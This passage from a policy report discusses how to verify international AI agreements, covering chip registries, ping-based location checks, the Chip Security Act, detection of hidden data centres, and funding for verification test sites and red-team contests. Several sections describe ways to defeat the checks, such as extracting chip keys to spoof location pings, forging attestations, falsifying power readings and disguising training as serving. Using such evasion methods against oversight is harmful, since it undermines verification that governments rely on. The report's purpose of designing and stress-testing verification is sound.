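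Two provisions in the bill would help. The first would let a licensed verifier subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation while remaining responsible for the whole. A group of five people who understood model security could then take part without being able to judge a company's entire safety programme. The second would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their independence and any barriers to entry.

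### What carries over to agreements between states

Company audits would give people practice in handling secret material, judging tests and assessing how well a developer protects its weights. The Illinois law and the federal bill also cover risks from models that developers use internally. Experience with these audits would be useful under an international agreement, where the most worrying model may be unreleased.

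But none of the three instruments requires an auditor to account for what a data centre's chips compute. The auditors would also get little experience with the systems that rival governments worry about most, because the Illinois law and the federal bill exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

A company could fill part of this gap by asking its auditor to compare the declared work at one site with the chip-hours available there. The auditor would learn how many chip-hours usually go unexplained at an honest company, which a treaty Verifier would need to know before treating unexplained chip-hours as suspicious. China would be unlikely to accept a report from a verifier licensed by the US Commerce Department, but its experts could study the published method and repeat it on their own machines.

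## Keeping track of chips and choosing where data centres go

An auditor can account for every chip-hour at one site and still learn nothing about a second, undeclared site. Checks on declared chips therefore become less useful as the number of undeclared chips grows.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Of the 34 kinds of measure it lists, 15 are for supervising known chips, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a dangerous model may need less and less computing power, and small sites are hard to find. If every new chip went into a supervised site, that search would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began. States can reduce the number of chips to search for by keeping reliable records now.

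Such a record is hard to put together years later. Owners resell chips through distributors and shell companies, firms close, and technicians throw broken chips away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that routed more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

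Even honest losses would confuse a later count. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 per cent of a country's 5 million chips fail each year and are scrapped without a record. After three years, about 294,000 chips would be missing for innocent reasons, and the government could claim that any chips it had hidden were among them.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. But Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of all these chips.

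### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry is a list that follows each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The table sets out what one might contain.

| Stage | What the registry would record | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, type of chip, and the public key that matches the secret key inside it | Compare with the factory's output and its purchases of memory |
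| Sale | Seller, buyer and the country where the chip may go | Compare with export papers and payments |
| Installation | Building, server and date | Visit the site, or test the chip's location remotely |
| Resale or move | Old and new owner, old and new site | Require matching reports from both owners |
| Scrapping | Serial number, reason and method of destruction | Witness the destruction or keep the remains |

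The first entry is the easiest to get right because so few companies make the parts. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also point to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If each chip needed eight memory units and the three firms had sold 8 million, chipmakers could have built at most a million chips. A factory that reported making 900,000 would have to account for the 800,000 memory units left over.

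Resales are harder to track. As a modest first step, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, proposed requiring a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. It suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, use its existing powers to impose this requirement.

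*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If the duty passed to each new owner instead, tracking would depend on smugglers' shell companies reporting themselves.

Two rival states would probably each keep their own registry, since a rival could use a full list of sites to choose targets. They could still make the records hard to falsify. Each month, a state could give its rival a cryptographic commitment to its registry without revealing any entries. If the two sides later reached an agreement, inspectors could open selected entries and confirm that nobody had rewritten them. A state could start before any negotiations.

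#### A 1 per cent error

A hypothetical registry that covers 5 million chips and is 99 per cent accurate would leave 50,000 chips unaccounted for, five times as many as at the site in the data-centre claim. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the missing chips would draw 70 megawatts in total.

This would be easy to miss in national statistics, because all 5 million chips would draw about 7,000 megawatts. A power company's records or a satellite image might well reveal a single building drawing 70 megawatts. But the owner could divide the chips among ten buildings of 7 megawatts each, and satellite images are much less reliable for detecting buildings of that size.

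Inspectors could test the registry by checking in person that a random sample of the listed chips are in their racks. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, checking 299 would give a 95 per cent chance of discovering at least one of them. This would not reveal chips that were never registered, which is why the factory's output and memory purchases also matter.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

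Satellite navigation is a poor way to check where a chip is. The signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Most proposals instead rely on measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, often called a ping.

A server at a known place, the landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers after t seconds can be at most c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres, so it cannot be in China. Landmarks in other places narrow the area further.

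A chip's owner can delay its answer but cannot speed it up, so a smuggled chip can seem further from the landmark than it is, but never nearer. A slow answer is weak evidence of smuggling, because a busy network also causes delay.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. It is much less useful for verifying a treaty, where the main worry is that the Prover has moved chips to a secret building in its own territory, perhaps ten miles from the declared one.

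Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another scheme, in which systems that a supplier sold together keep contacting one another. The supplier learns that they are still together, though not exactly where, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. Treaty verifiers could combine this with an inspector's visit, which would establish where the group was on a particular day.

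All these checks depend on the key inside the chip staying secret. Someone who extracted it could put it in a small computer in Singapore, which would answer the checks while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical peculiarities instead. Their method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

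A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a ping, so someone has to visit the site to find out why. This is partly why CSET favours a central ping system backed by physical inspections. It expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks supporters have paid too little attention to the system's weaknesses.

Cost estimates vary with what they include. According to research cited by Transformer, the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. CSET calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial". Landmarks, a reporting service and inspectors would presumably cost far more than the update.

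### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, under the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

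The Act does not specify the method. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not begin until December 2027.

A ping would qualify as a mechanism, but so would "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits at predictable times would let the buyer move incriminating equipment beforehand. The Commerce Department could avoid this by choosing random visits or a ping when it writes the rules. CSET would start with a flexible approach, letting companies test several methods before BIS decided whether to require one.

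The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether pings are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

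### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia has since acted before the law required it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. This is only about one in 200 of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

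The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description from May, the agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. For the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also checks signed attestations once a day or on demand. The older Hopper chips do not support these checks, so Nvidia has less protection against owners who send false readings.

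It is less clear how the software establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server readings and communication delays. Nvidia's description in May did not mention delays, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not given a timetable or the exact method it will use in audits. Until Nvidia publishes the method, outsiders cannot estimate how often the software would miss a smuggled chip.

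A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In November the Commerce Department issued rules against using data centres in third countries to get around its export controls. Enforcing these rules requires records of customers as well as chips.

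### Fears of back doors and off-switches

Many buyers fear that a tracking feature could become a back door (a hidden way into the machine) or let a foreign government switch the chip off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

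Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that they want the same. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia makes a similar point about its Fleet Intelligence software, which TechSpot reports can monitor GPUs but cannot disable them. Nvidia has also published the source code of the software's agent, so customers can see what data it collects.

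These replies deal with the current bill and software, but a buyer who keeps chips for five years also has to consider later versions. Nvidia presented the monitoring service as opt-in in December 2025, but within a year it had become compulsory for one group of foreign customers. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they run, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). If an American agency controlled the licences, refusing to renew one would have much the same effect as an off-switch.

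A ping needs very little access, because the chip only has to sign a number and return it. This exposes none of the data the chip is processing and gives the sender no way to stop the chip. But publishing the agent's code does not prove that the chip can do nothing else, so rivals would still need a way to inspect a finished chip.

Governments could avoid much of this dispute by relying on methods that add nothing to the chip. A registry needs only serial numbers, and inspectors can read those from the hardware and put seals on the servers. Inspections take more labour than pings, and CSET expects pings to be cheaper in the long run as the number of chips grows. The extra labour may still be worth paying for when the governments are rivals.

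### What a state can do alone

A state can look for undeclared data centres from space without anyone's permission. A big AI site gives off a lot of heat, so it needs conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Can satellites pick it out? |
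|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Usually, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Difficult |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign |

The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from one open-source project that used a computer program to classify satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample. The four it missed had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. An intelligence agency with better images might do better, but deliberate concealment would make the task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

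Infrared images show heat, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they can reveal undeclared data centres. It also rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection. A government can ask its own utilities which customers draw a large, steady load day and night. To get this information abroad, it would need the other government's cooperation or its own spies.

A suspicious load doesn't prove that a building is running AI, because cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. The same paper found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training gives false alarms. Investigators would therefore use power records to choose which buildings to examine more closely.

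#### Following the supply chain

Investigators can also follow the chips instead of looking for buildings. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. Tracking shipments this way needs no change to the chip, but it works only for shipments that already look suspicious.

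Some of this work does not require the powers of an intelligence agency. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a chip importer worth $4.6 billion.

Finished AI models can also contain evidence of the chips used to make them. Before training, a developer fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the GPU that generates them. Some of that pattern can survive training. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes how the researcher Will Depue used it to trace six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of one DeepSeek model's starting values on a Blackwell chip, but could not do so on an older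 H100. The method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had named it.

The method works only if a developer has published the model's weights, and a developer who knows about the method could evade it by generating the starting values differently. It also doesn't show where the chips were, since a Chinese company might have rented them in another country.

Insiders could fill some of these gaps. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected as a result of their information on chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026). The bill would also bar employers from retaliating and require BIS to begin a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. These incentives would work better against commercial smuggling than against a secret state project, where a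 whistleblower may fear prison or worse.

States should keep using several of these methods after signing an agreement. Intelligence agencies may not want to reveal how they found a site, but they could give inspectors the address and let them confirm it by visiting.

### Building where inspectors can go

Once someone has found a data centre, inspectors have to be able to enter it. To make that easier, Harack and colleagues propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. A government that builds one inside a naval base may later have to choose between refusing inspectors and letting a rival's experts into the base.

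The rule costs little if a government applies it before construction, when it may only mean choosing another plot of land with a good power supply. Moving a finished data centre would be extremely expensive. The rule also needs no new technology, and a government that follows it loses very little even if it never signs an agreement.

New data centres in the United States only partly follow the rule. Nvidia is supplying seven new systems to the national laboratories at Argonne, which is civilian, and Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and will be at Argonne, where inspections should be easier to arrange. In July 2025 the Department of Energy also named four federal sites for new AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both have facilities for nuclear weapons work.

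Computers that do weapons calculations have a good reason to be at a weapons laboratory, and a state would probably exclude them from inspection in any case. The rule matters more for commercial data centres, which could be built elsewhere. If a commercial data centre shares a secure site with military computers, a Verifier may have to treat all the chips there as undeclared, even if the registry lists them all.

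If a government has already chosen such a site, it could reduce the problem by giving the commercial buildings their own road, fence and power supply, and by keeping military work out of them. For new sites, the agencies that lease federal land or issue building permits could also ask whether foreign inspectors would be able to reach the building without passing anything secret.

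## Paying for prototypes, test sites and attempts to break them

A government can choose a better site for a data centre at little cost, but network taps and sealed enclosures need engineers to build them and other engineers to try to break them. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and possibly only £5 million, on technical verification research for international agreements, and counts about 15 full-time engineers in fewer than a dozen projects. Milton runs Amodo, the firm building the pilot recomputation system, and acknowledges having an interest in more funding.

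Funders can pay for a team's time, machines that many teams share, the solution to a stated problem, or attempts to break someone else's solution.

### Grants

A grant pays a team before it has produced anything, so it suits early work whose result nobody can specify in advance. The largest itemised example is a round of about $4.1 million for FlexHEG, a design in which a guarantee processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of about $1.34 million to the company Earendil for two projects, $1.23 million to Amodo and $461,000 to TamperSec, a hardware security firm. Almost all the rest was for academic researchers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, $1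 million; and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

The fund's method favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that every adviser finds acceptable. This makes sense in a young field where nobody knows which design will work. Amodo is now building its pilot, although its grant was for general support, not that project.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, expected to award another $2–10 million. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, asked for devices that could be ready within one to five years, preferably as software updates or additions to existing chips. Longview also offered to consider a grant of $2–10 million to start an organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs in two or three years. These sums are expected awards, so they can't be added to the total spent.

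The main weakness of grants is that the funder has to pick the team beforehand. The team may build a device that works only in its own laboratory, and it has little reason to try hard to break what it has built. Longview tried to limit this by asking applicants which attacker their device was meant to withstand. Longview thinks hardware can deter a government that would cheat only if it expected to escape detection, but probably can't stop one that doesn't mind being caught.

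### Shared test sites

Most teams can't test their ideas because AI hardware is too expensive. IFP puts the price of one advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and of a rack-scale system at over $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Amodo's grant was too small to buy one rack-scale system, and the whole 2024 round would have bought only one, with about $1 million left for salaries.

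Renting chips from a cloud company is much cheaper, but the company is unlikely to let a customer cut into its network cables or open its servers. A shared test site spreads the cost over several teams and lets them tamper with the machines. IFP hopes AI and cloud companies will lend or donate the hardware.

Lucid Computing, a verification startup, offers a small version of this in Sunnyvale, California. According to its *Lab Access Program*, qualified researchers can use its space in a working data centre for free if they publish what they find. They can practise installing monitoring equipment and see how cables, power and access are managed. The site has one cabinet and no guaranteed GPUs, so it is unsuitable for measuring a training run across a cluster.

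#### Lucid's test site in Europe

Lucid Computing's other site is inside a government-funded research institute in Europe whose clusters run real workloads. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to add verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips. The system is meant to determine where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded on them.

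A small security board starts up before the server, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. Confidential computing reports which model is loaded, and a network device measures and restricts the traffic. A separate computer in the cluster compares these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, so nobody can remove a receipt unnoticed.

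The institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid first. It will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. Lucid and the institute are to agree on publication rules before the tests begin, and they will publish failures too. This keeps Lucid from choosing easy attacks or hiding bad results, as it could under an ordinary grant.

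Lucid's announcement gives targets but no results yet. One target is to estimate computation from power readings with an error of at most 10 per cent. At the site with 10,000 chips, an error that size would be 720,000 chip-hours a month, or 1,000 chips running all the time. A treaty Verifier would need other evidence to reduce this uncertainty. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

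Even so, the project addresses a serious shortage. Lucid cites an Amodo survey, which found that nobody had begun attacking recomputation systems and that work on securing the machines used for re-runs was not on track. Lucid plans to build its own recomputation prototypes for red teams to attack.

#### What a bigger site might cost

Britain is already paying for a much larger test site for a different purpose. *Scaling Compute*, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, describes a laboratory where startups and researchers can try out new kinds of AI hardware in complete racks. ARIA is contributing £50 million and a government department £20 million. The total is more than four times Milton's highest estimate of all spending on verification.

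Milton suggests running verification experiments in data centres that Britain is building anyway, which would be cheaper. The British government set a precedent around 1988–1990, when it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets.

A test site can also go out of date. Nvidia has released two newer families of chips since the H100, and a seal or sensor made for one server may not fit the next. A funder therefore has to budget for replacement hardware and staff to keep the site current.

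### A consortium to coordinate the work

No organisation is responsible for having verification tools ready by the time governments want them. IFP proposes creating one, the AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC). AI companies would lead it together with CAISI, the federal AI testing centre at NIST, which the Trump administration has since renamed CAISSI. Philanthropists would supply some of the money.

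AIVEC would first decide which claims about AI workloads it wanted to be able to verify, and by when. It would then give out grants, arrange test sites, run prizes and coordinate the building of a data centre designed for verification. The data centre would show whether parts that work separately also work together, at a reasonable cost, on the kinds of jobs frontier companies run.

Philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, but IFP gives three reasons for involving it. Rival companies may cooperate more closely if the government leads, officials know what an agreement would have to verify, and their participation would make the technology more credible. IFP admits that American leadership could also make other governments trust the tools less, but it would accept that to start sooner.

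That may be a problem, because a tool that China won't accept is of little use in an agreement with China. AIVEC could cheaply reduce the risk by publishing its designs and letting foreign researchers attack the prototypes. AIVEC would also need a capable CAISI. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, though that would fund all of the centre's work, not just AIVEC.

### Prizes and bounties

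With a prize, the funder pays only for success and doesn't need to know who is likely to achieve it, but it has to define success exactly.

IFP suggests two problems for early prizes. One is to reduce the computation needed for cryptographic proofs of AI work. The ZPrize competitions, in which industry paid more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs, are an encouraging precedent. Average speeds improved 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the competition, and up to 150 times in one category. FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model. If a prize achieved the same average gains for FlashProve, this would fall to between 6 and 31 times. That would still be too much for proving every reply, but it would allow a much larger sample.

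The other problem is to work out from readings of power, temperature and chip use whether a data centre is training a model or serving one. IFP points to early evidence that this may be trivial if the operator isn't hiding anything. It therefore wants the prize money to go to methods that keep working when someone tampers with the readings, not to ones that work only when the operator is honest.

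Prizes also favour teams that already have money and machines, because each team pays for its own attempt. A funder could offer access to a test site along with the prize, but it would then have to choose among the applicants, much as it would with a grant.

American agencies can start quickly because a 2010 law lets them run prize competitions, have a nonprofit administer them and accept private money for the prizes. The law forbids agencies to favour a company in return for a donation.

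A bounty is a payment for finding a flaw in something that already exists. Longview lists three ways to fund the search for flaws: paying a dedicated team, running a closed competition for vetted experts who get time and equipment, or opening the competition to everyone. An open competition may attract people the funder has never heard of. But breaking a chip can take months and expensive laboratory equipment, so for hardware a paid team is likely to get further. Longview's ideal applicant would both attack the devices itself and run contests for outsiders.

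Longview is especially interested in flaws that no one can repair once a chip is made. If a bounty reveals such a flaw before chipmakers settle their next design, they can still fix it in that design. An unclaimed bounty could mean that the device is secure or that the reward is too low for the work involved. Someone who learned how to forge an Nvidia attestation might also be able to sell the method to a government for more than a charity would pay, and a government that found the method itself would probably keep it secret.

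### A contest with mock agreements

IFP's most ambitious proposal is a contest in which teams make agreements about real computers and win money for breaking them. Lucid is among the groups developing the idea. It would work as follows:

1. AIVEC asks AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might one day want.
2. Teams submit designs for verification systems. They might come from AI companies or from government testing institutes.
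3. A panel of experts looks for flaws in the designs on paper and admits the best teams.
4. Each team gets a budget and full control of a small cluster that draws less than 1 megawatt. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, this allows about 700 chips.
5. The teams train and serve real models while bound by a series of mock agreements. One might forbid all training, and another might forbid answering questions about how to make viruses more dangerous. A team can install any verification device on its own cluster, and on another team's cluster if both agree.
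6. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without being caught, and to teams that can prove that another team broke one.

The organisers would need to know which teams had cheated. Each team could give them a cryptographic commitment to its plan at the start of a round and reveal the plan at the end. The organisers would also have to penalise false accusations, or a team could win by accusing everybody.

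#### What the contest could measure

The contest could measure how often people find a trick that the designer never considered, and how often an honest operator has a broken cable at the wrong moment. A design on paper can't show either, though it can show that a certain trick should fail.

In a hypothetical exercise of 60 rounds, teams cheat in 20 and behave honestly in 40. The other teams catch 15 of the cheats and wrongly accuse 4 of the honest operators. The system therefore detects 75 per cent of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If operators were cheating at one in 20 real data centres, about seven in ten accusations would be wrong. No government would want to end a treaty on that evidence, so the designers would know to reduce false alarms first.

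The contest could also measure how much a verification system slows down normal work, how long teams take to detect a violation and how much computation the cheating team completes before then. It might show how much hiding a violation slows the cheating team down. If that team had to give up 40 per cent of its chips' speed to disguise training as serving, the verification system would be useful even if it missed the violation.

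Even if all 20 cheats were caught, the system might still miss as many as 14 per cent of cheats in the long run, because 20 attempts are a small sample. IFP also warns that the teams can't match the best a major government could do. They are unlikely to blackmail a technician or plant a back door in a chip factory, so IFP wants experts to examine the designs on paper too.

Some rules may be impossible to verify in principle. IFP gives the example of a rule that allows a company to train a model further only if the purpose is to make it safer. It would be useful to discover this through a contest before a government agreed to such a rule.

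The closest thing a government has funded is a British contest for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a contract of up to £10 million, lasting up to three years, to build an "arena" for open competitions. *ARIA Scaling Trust* mentions a multi-million-pound prize pool for the strongest teams. The teams will test whether agents can negotiate and work together securely. They won't check what a data centre computes, but AIVEC could learn from the arena how much such a contest costs to run and how to score it.

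### What governments have started

IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes that would let AI companies prove how they use their chips, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund the underlying science. A government research programme can pay for years of work that has no commercial market, and DARPA has security expertise that a startup lacks. But such a programme can be slow to start, and officials may choose topics that only partly overlap with what a Verifier needs.

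The two agencies do have a joint AI programme, AI Forge, developed with CAISI. Its three topics, taken from the White House's AI Action Plan, are understanding how models work, keeping control of them and making them resist attacks (DARPA, 2026). The NSF says experts from government and industry have drawn up 15 research challenges for university-led teams. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page for prospective participants, lists 129 institutions but no active projects.

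DARPA also launched the CLARA programme in February 2026. According to Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026), it aims to produce AI components whose reasoning people can check by logical proof. CAISI has been working on tests of models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

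These programmes may make models safer or easier to evaluate, but none is designed to establish what a data centre's chips are doing. Britain's larger programmes have the same limitation. UK AISI leads a £27 million fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme, listed in its *Funding opportunities*, is for secure dealings between AI agents.

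One small British grant is more directly relevant to AI verification. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification" at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham. ARIA's grants of this type are initially worth up to £500,000.

| Money | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG grants, 2024 | $4.1 million | Verification hardware | Recommended for payment |
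| Longview's call | $2–10 million | Verification hardware and attacks on it | Expected awards; call closed |
| ARIA project at Manchester and Birmingham | Up to £500,000 at first | "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification" | Active |
| UK AISI's alignment fund | £27 million | Alignment | Committed to another purpose |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Trust between AI agents | Committed to another purpose |
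| NSF X-Labs | $1.5 billion over ten years | Technical problems too big for ordinary laboratories | Allocated, but not specifically to verification |
| British verification project | £10 million | Verification research | Proposed by Milton |
| CAISI's budget | At least $84 million a year | All of CAISI's work | Proposed by IFP |

The NSF could spend some of the X-Labs money on verification without asking Congress for more. In Britain, Milton proposes that UK AISI start a verification team and fund outside groups. As a first step, UK AISI could review pilots under development, including Amodo's, and test them by trying to disguise training as serving. That would need staff time but no new grants.

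### Paying before anyone has agreed on the rules

IFP's model for a DARPA programme is Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests. DARPA, then called ARPA, began it in 1959, four years before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, within days of the treaty taking effect. If ARPA had waited until the treaty was signed, the satellites would not have been ready until some years after it took effect.

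Vela also paid for research on detecting underground explosions by their seismic waves. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so the research did little to help verify it. The research became valuable in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests.

The comparison is imperfect because ARPA knew it had to detect nuclear explosions, even though it didn't know which tests a treaty would ban. An AI agreement, by contrast, might limit the number of chips, the size of training runs, the data that developers use or what models may do for their users. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that some tools can check several of these rules, while others can check only one. The table gives a rough idea of which investments would still be useful if the planned rules changed.

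| What the money buys | Rules it could help verify | What might make it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Test sites and experienced attackers | Almost any | Little, if someone keeps the hardware current |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Any that need equipment in the other side's building | New servers with a different shape or cooling system |
| Network taps and sealed clusters for re-runs | Any about declared work | An agreement that only limits the number of chips |
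| Software that tells training from serving | Bans on training | An agreement that allows training but restricts its content |
| Limits on outgoing data | Bans on large training runs | Training methods that need little communication |
| Searches for one kind of training data | Bans on that data | Governments worrying about something else |

A cautious funder would start at the top of the table. But at least a few teams have to build complete systems for particular rules, so that there is something to test at the test sites.

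People in the field disagree about how many systems to fund. Amodo and Lucid want many teams to build different designs so that governments have a choice. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that researchers who expect to have little time must commit to a design rather than keep every option open, and that the field suffers from the lack of a shared goal. With only about 15 engineers, six competing designs would get two or three engineers each.

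But an early bet can go wrong. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* called cryptographic proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI and favoured adding new hardware to chips, though it supported continued work on proofs. FlashProve has since made proofs practical for samples of a large model's replies, while the FlexHEG hardware still needs many engineer-years of work. A funder who had backed only the new hardware would have missed the faster progress on proofs.

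Two or three complete designs that share test sites and common parts would be a reasonable compromise. One candidate came from a workshop FLI organised in Berkeley, where about 40 people from companies, universities and nonprofits mostly agreed on a first version to build. It combines devices added to existing data centres with a sealed cluster for checking declared work. Participants thought small demonstrations could use ordinary parts and still resemble what a treaty would need.

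They disagreed on whether having such a system would change political leaders' decisions. If it didn't, most of the treaty-specific work would go unused, but some of the tools would still be useful domestically. IFP gives the example of rival companies proving to one another that none had trained a model on research into making viruses more dangerous. Each company might accept that restriction if it knew its competitors were keeping to it too.

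## What individuals can do

By Tom Milton's count, only about 15 engineers work full-time on AI verification, so a single newcomer matters. People with other skills can press their employers to support verification or report violations they see at work.

### Technical work

Most of the skills the field lacks come from outside AI research. Network taps require data-centre networking engineers and people who can program FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. High-speed trading firms employ such people. Cryptographers could reduce the computation that proofs require, and arms control veterans know what inspectors and governments have agreed on before.

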